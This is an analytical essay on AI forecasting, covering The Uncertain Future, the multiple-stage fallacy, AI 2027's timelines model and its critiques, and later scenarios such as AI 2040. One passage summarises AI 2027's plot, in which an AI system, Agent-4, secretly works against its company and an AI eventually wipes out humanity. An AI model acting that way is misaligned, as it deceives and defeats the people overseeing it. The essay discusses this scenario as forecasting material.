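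The scale of AI projects has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that a national project could train a model with 10,000 times the computation of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and about 500 times that of the largest model so far. This implies that the largest model had already used about 20 times as much computation as GPT-4. Some of that growth came from cheaper chips rather than larger budgets. Epoch AI also projects that 10 to 80 notable models will have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and tens to hundreds by 2030.

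These figures are about training, while The Uncertain Future's hardware condition concerns the computing power needed to run a copy of a brain. Today's large models aren't copies of brains, so they belong to the non-neuromorphic route, for which the application has no hardware condition. If a user changes their mind about Moore's law or budgets, that half of the forecast won't change unless they also redraw the distribution over dates by hand.

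The continuous-time Bayes nets that Rayhawk and colleagues describe are more flexible than the model in the help pages, because one variable can speed up or slow down another. Suppose a breakthrough in brain modelling has a 2% yearly rate while hardware is scarce and a 10% rate once it is plentiful. If hardware becomes plentiful after ten years, the chance of a breakthrough within 20 years is 1 − e^(−0.2 − 1.0), or 70%, compared with 33% if hardware stays scarce. A net could also represent an early success attracting money, or a war slowing chip-making without ending research.

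The documented model has little of this. It draws most of its unknowns once, at the start, and compares them with one another as the years pass. Enhanced researchers speed up AI, but they don't speed up enhancement itself or change the risk of disaster. Mathematically, such a model can still be a special case of a continuous-time Bayes net, and Rayhawk and colleagues openly say they chose to "freeze in" one structure. The FAQ gives a practical reason: "the world doesn't fit into a web app". But the paper's name for the formalism suggests a richer set of causes than the user gets.

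A commenter in the LessWrong thread *[LINK] Nick Szabo* later called the software "mostly supposed to be a conceptual demonstration". The commenter added that a better tool would learn from historical data, such as the rate at which technologies get cheaper with experience, and would account for constant factors that nobody knows precisely. The paper also proposes extensions of this kind. Another comment in the thread recommends the software as the most reasonable public tool for getting a coherent opinion about AI out of someone. The two comments are compatible, because a tool can show people what their beliefs imply without producing a reliable forecast.

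### Is it wise to split a forecast into steps?

In a 2016 Facebook post, Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, attacked what he called the "multiple-stage fallacy", a style of reasoning that resembles the application's first formula. A forecaster who reasons this way lists the stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies the probabilities and gets a very small number.

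The main example was an article by the statistician Nate Silver from August 2015, which listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each at best a 50% chance, and 0.5⁶ is about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at about 75%. Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind such results:

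- Each probability should assume that the earlier stages succeeded. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, and people find it hard to imagine being that surprised.
- There may be ways around a stage. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth stage.
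- People prefer middling probabilities. A cautious forecaster who gives 80% to each of ten stages that deserve 95% ends up with 11% instead of 60%.

Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way, and cited Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had used conditional probabilities throughout and that no other route to revival seemed nearly as likely. He conceded that it is hard to fully imagine what one would believe after several surprises, and that the first version of his estimate had included so many "other" ways to fail that they added up to 75%. But businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and Kaufman says this works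 much better than guessing the total.

Businesses can measure those rates, but nobody can do so for the invention of human-level AI. A commenter under the repost of Yudkowsky's essay quoted a more relevant remark from the discussion on Kaufman's Facebook post. Someone who had forecast for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters used staged estimates all the time. Neither side offers more than a few examples. Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically correct, so the dispute is about whether people can estimate them well, and a ban on the method seems too strong.

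The Uncertain Future avoids some of this problem. It multiplies only three probabilities and includes a second route to AI. Its instructions tell users to estimate the computing power needed as though neuromorphic AI were definitely possible, but it doesn't ask what they would believe about brain science if hardware had already proved sufficient. Overly cautious estimates can still make the result too low, even with three stages. For example, 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9 is about 80%, while 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 is about 44%. When any one of several unlikely events is enough, as with disasters, giving each a middling probability makes the total too high. The application uses both kinds of calculation, so its errors may partly cancel, but not necessarily.

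The FAQ makes a modest case for splitting, on the grounds that two ways of reaching an answer are better than one. If a user's overall impression differs greatly from the calculated result, at least one is wrong. The user may have combined the pieces badly, in which case the calculation should help. But the overall impression may also draw on knowledge that the questions don't cover, and in that case the builders don't claim to know which estimate is better. They also warn that people usually adjust too little from a number someone else has supplied. This applies to the expert presets too. They help people who know nothing about nuclear risk, but they may also pull everyone's answers towards the builders' reading of a few quotations.

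Splitting has a clearer advantage when two people disagree. Suppose both accept the running example, but one loads the Kurzweil preset for the brain's computing needs and the other loads Bostrom's. They finish at 58% and about 40% for AI by 2033, and they can trace the difference to their estimates for the brain. If they differ instead over the date of non-neuromorphic AI, the Moravec preset gives 95% and the Hofstadter preset 22%. The application can't help them find the source of this much larger disagreement, because it covers that date with a single question.

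## Does the objection hold against later AI scenarios such as AI 2027?

Salamon, one of the 2009 authors, took the argument further in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), written with Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director. They declined to tell detailed stories about AI because a story made of many probable steps is itself improbable. They looked instead for outcomes that many different paths could reach, which can be likely even when every story about them is unlikely. They compared these outcomes to the evolution of eyes.

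Other forecasters built models that resemble The Uncertain Future. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" used the brain, among other things, to estimate how much computation training a transformative AI system would take, then estimated when a project could afford it. The Uncertain Future's hardware condition is similar but assumes a fixed budget, whereas Cotra let spending grow. Moravec and Kurzweil had compared brains with affordable computers well before 2009, so the similarity doesn't show that Cotra drew on the paper.

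Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the scenario AI 2027, built something closer to the 2009 application. *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* (Kokotajlo, 2020) lists developments that might matter before advanced AI arrives, from faster chips to global catastrophes. Users give each one a probability, and a button that Kokotajlo made with Asya Bergal draws a random future. The button ignores correlations between developments, so users have to discard combinations that make no sense. Kokotajlo's workaround was to enter probabilities for only the next five years, draw a result, revise the probabilities to reflect it, and repeat.

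The result is a different kind of story from the one that Rayhawk and colleagues criticised. In the earlier example of ten variables, each with a 70% chance of going as expected, a best-guess story contains no surprises, while a random draw contains three on average. Kokotajlo thought that drawing futures at random was less biased than the usual way of imagining them. It also helped to check the numbers. When some futures came out "too crazy", Kokotajlo decided that the probabilities behind them were probably too high.

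### Why forecasters went back to stories

A year later Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a best-guess history of the following five years. It came out of a workshop on vignettes, which are short future histories of AI. AI Impacts was collecting them, partly to check whether abstract views about AI could be turned into plausible concrete scenarios. Kokotajlo wrote an account of 2022, took it as given, then wrote 2023, and so on. This method guards against picking an ending and arranging events to reach it, a common fault in fiction.

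The post's predictions did well. According to the AI 2027 team, it anticipated chain-of-thought reasoning (models working through problems in writing), American controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs, all more than a year before ChatGPT. The blogger Scott Alexander listed some misses in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The export controls came in 2022 instead of 2024, AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than predicted, and the expected rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. The post's overall record is good evidence of Kokotajlo's skill but weaker evidence for the method, since people tend to forget the scenarios that failed.

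Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) defend detailed scenarios in *AI 2027*. They acknowledge that theirs is one of many possible futures and call the task "impossible". But they argue that filling in the whole picture made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their minds about how likely something was. Concrete predictions also let people check later who was right. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

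The AI 2027 team compares its project to the US military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would follow the script. The comparison suits the 25 exercises better than the published text, because a military that games out a war many times doesn't plan around one result. The comparison doesn't conflict with the 2009 paper, which objected to stories as forecasts and didn't discuss using them to find gaps in an argument. But the team also wanted a forecast, and named "predictive accuracy" as its goal.

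### How likely did its authors think AI 2027 was?

AI 2027 follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems speed up its own research. In February 2027 China steals one of these systems, Agent-2. By March OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but faster and more cheaply. By September its successor, Agent-4, is better than any human at AI research and is secretly working against the company. A whistleblower leaks the evidence, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to carry on. In the "race" ending they do, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and people stay in control. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome.

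Unlike Kurzweil in 2005, the AI 2027 team published probability distributions alongside the story. When it came out, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for these events, but their medians were later. Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, explained that Kokotajlo's median for when AI research takes off had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept the earlier date because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, and "because it would be annoying to change". Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that co-wrote the timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

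Alexander suggested thinking of AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means about a 20% chance that events move at least that quickly. The whole plot is much less likely. Suppose that, given such speed, there is a 50% chance that one company is well ahead, a 50% chance that China then steals its model, and a 50% chance that evidence of a hostile AI then leaks. The chance of all this happening is 2.5%, before counting the other details.

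Setting a story in the most likely year creates a problem that the 2009 paper didn't discuss. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year comes before its median, so a story set in that year will probably be too early. For a log-normal distribution with a standard deviation of a factor of 1.65, the chance that the event has happened by its most likely date is 31%. With a factor of 2.72, it is 16%. Kokotajlo's own forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks has this shape. The most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of reaching that level by then, as the philosopher Toby Ord reports in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026).

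Many readers missed this. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within a few weeks, and Ord notes that many news outlets reported the scenario as a sharp prediction. In November 2025 the team added a note to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings". Two months later they published a clarification in which, according to Longterm Wiki, they stressed that they had never been confident that AGI (artificial general intelligence) would arrive in 2027.

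AI 2027 avoided the fault that Rayhawk and colleagues found in Kurzweil, but much of the coverage still reduced its forecast to one date. This doesn't prove that vivid detail made readers overconfident, because a headline has room for only one year even when the forecast is dull. The story may even have improved some people's estimates. Someone who had given superhuman AI by 2030 almost no chance, but thought it might happen after reading the story, moved closer to the authors' actual probability distribution.

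### The dispute over the timelines model

titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist, also criticised the calculations behind the dates in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal examined the code, concentrating on a model that extends a trend measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The trend tracks the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI completes with 80% reliability. The model starts at 15 minutes in 2025, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

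The forecasters gave a weight of roughly 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

which never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* is. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks that take a person ten years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes. They take about 37 months on this curve, compared with 73 months if every doubling takes 4.5. If AI in 2025 could manage only tasks of 15 *nanoseconds*, the curve would still reach ten years in about 45 months, just eight months later. The starting point hardly matters, because the assumed 10% acceleration produces most of the result, and the original model treated that 10% as certain.

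titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. The superhuman coder arrives within a year on one of them, in about ten years on another, and never on a third.

This criticism also applies to the 2009 proposal. The AI 2027 forecasters had done much of what Rayhawk and colleagues recommended. They estimated the components separately, gave most of them log-normal distributions and used a computer to combine them. But wide input distributions can't make up for a doubtful assumption about the shape of the curve, just as they couldn't make up for The Uncertain Future's fixed structure. titotal suspected that AI 2027 spread because it combined a compelling story with seemingly rigorous research. If so, the model may have given the story more credibility than it deserved.

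In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2025) admitted several errors and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. With Lifland's inputs, the corrections moved the model's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

They stood by the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, and an ordinary exponential never reaches infinity in a finite time. This is a reasonable argument that growth must speed up at some point, but it doesn't show that the speed-up has already begun or that each doubling should take 10% less time.

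titotal had also argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little support. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that people can't avoid relying on some view of when AGI will arrive. Someone who ignores the question and starts a long law degree has in effect assumed that AGI is far away. They considered "vibes+modeling" better than vibes alone. That is close to the 2009 case for formal tools, and the corrections support it in one respect. Critics could find a bug in the code and measure its effect in months, which they couldn't have done with a hunch. The story was harder to correct. The team added notes to the website but left the plot in 2027.

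### Checking the story against events

A detailed scenario is easier to test than a distribution over dates. If someone gives human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving in 2025 and it doesn't arrive, they learn little, because the probability of each later year rises by only about a twentieth of its previous value. AI 2027 made 15 numerical predictions that could be checked within a year, and the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, checked them in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

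| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's advantage over other American companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, the numerical measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. The team then used the scenario to estimate that, if progress continued at that pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

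The AI 2027 team graded its own predictions, and the results depend partly on its choices. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the team averaged the results by category. Counting every prediction equally would have produced a result of 75%. The length of coding tasks grew at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected trajectory, but at 0.66 times the pace of the one the team originally published, which contained an error.

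Events have since moved back towards the scenario. In a comment at Second Thoughts, one of the graders reported that revenue had exceeded the prediction by a wider margin since the review. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), published on Astral Codex Ten in July, Alexander credited AI 2027 with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. The team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

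AI 2027 was most clearly wrong about OpenBrain's lead, which matters to the plot because the company does so much in secret with models that nobody else has. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which the AI Futures Project published in January 2026, two rivals trail OpenBrain by only a month. Rayhawk and colleagues would expect this kind of failure. A specific detail turned out wrong even though the forecast of fast progress held up, and the team needed another story to explore what followed from the change.

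### From prediction to planning

The team has since separated its models from its stories more clearly. On December 31, 2025, the AI Futures Project released an update to its AI Futures Model, an interactive forecast of when AI will reach key milestones and how quickly progress would then accelerate. Its main milestone is the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The model is one of the closest later counterparts to The Uncertain Future because it is a web tool that turns assumptions into dates.

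The next big scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), describes what the team thinks governments should do and isn't presented as a forecast. In it, the United States and China delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) calls the central idea a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries develop AI gradually under an international agreement.

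This is Plan A of five, the others being Plans B, C, D and S. SmarterX describes Plan B as confronting China with an American-led coalition and Plan C as using up America's lead. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, reports that the authors also gave odds for the plans. On its home page, the AI Futures Project shows its members' probability distributions for the automation of software engineering, with a bracket marking the dates used in the five plans. Visitors can easily see how much probability falls outside those dates, which was much less obvious in the original AI 2027 narrative.

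A recommendation can be worth following even if it is unlikely to happen, so the conjunction rule doesn't count against publishing one, though it still limits how much anyone should rely on the plan. One reader commented under the announcement that the scenario seems to assume political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of AI by 2028, and that it leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies. AI 2040 explores the policy choices that The Uncertain Future left out, but as a narrative, which makes a missing branch easy to overlook.

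Another approach is to choose scenarios that cover the important differences. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has five, arranged by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control it. Each has two possible endings. This answers the complaint about single storylines better than AI 2027 does. But a set of scenarios also needs probabilities. Without them, a policymaker may treat all ten endings as equally likely, which is itself a forecast and probably a bad one.

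Ord's *Broad Timelines* comes closest to what Rayhawk and colleagues wanted. It argues that people should stop debating whether timelines are short or long and plan for a wide range of dates, because well-informed experts disagree and many of them are very unsure themselves. Kokotajlo is one of the best-known believers in short timelines, yet his 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI runs from 2027 to after 2050. Ord reads that distribution as a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. Planning only for the next term, because it is the most likely, would ignore 65% of the probability.

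Ord also explains what a distribution would change in practice, which the 2009 paper did not. He argues that governments should prepare more for early arrival, when the world would be least ready. They shouldn't pick whichever plausible date suits them, or wait for the uncertainty to resolve, since it may last until transformative AI arrives. People who already work on AI risk should put more effort into projects that take years to produce results, such as building research fields and training students. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.

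That last figure depends on whose distribution the reader accepts. Ord's median is 2038 and Kokotajlo's is 2030, although they define the milestone differently. Kokotajlo's estimate gives a five-year project begun in 2026 less than an even chance of finishing before AI matches the best human experts, so the book would lose more than half its expected value.
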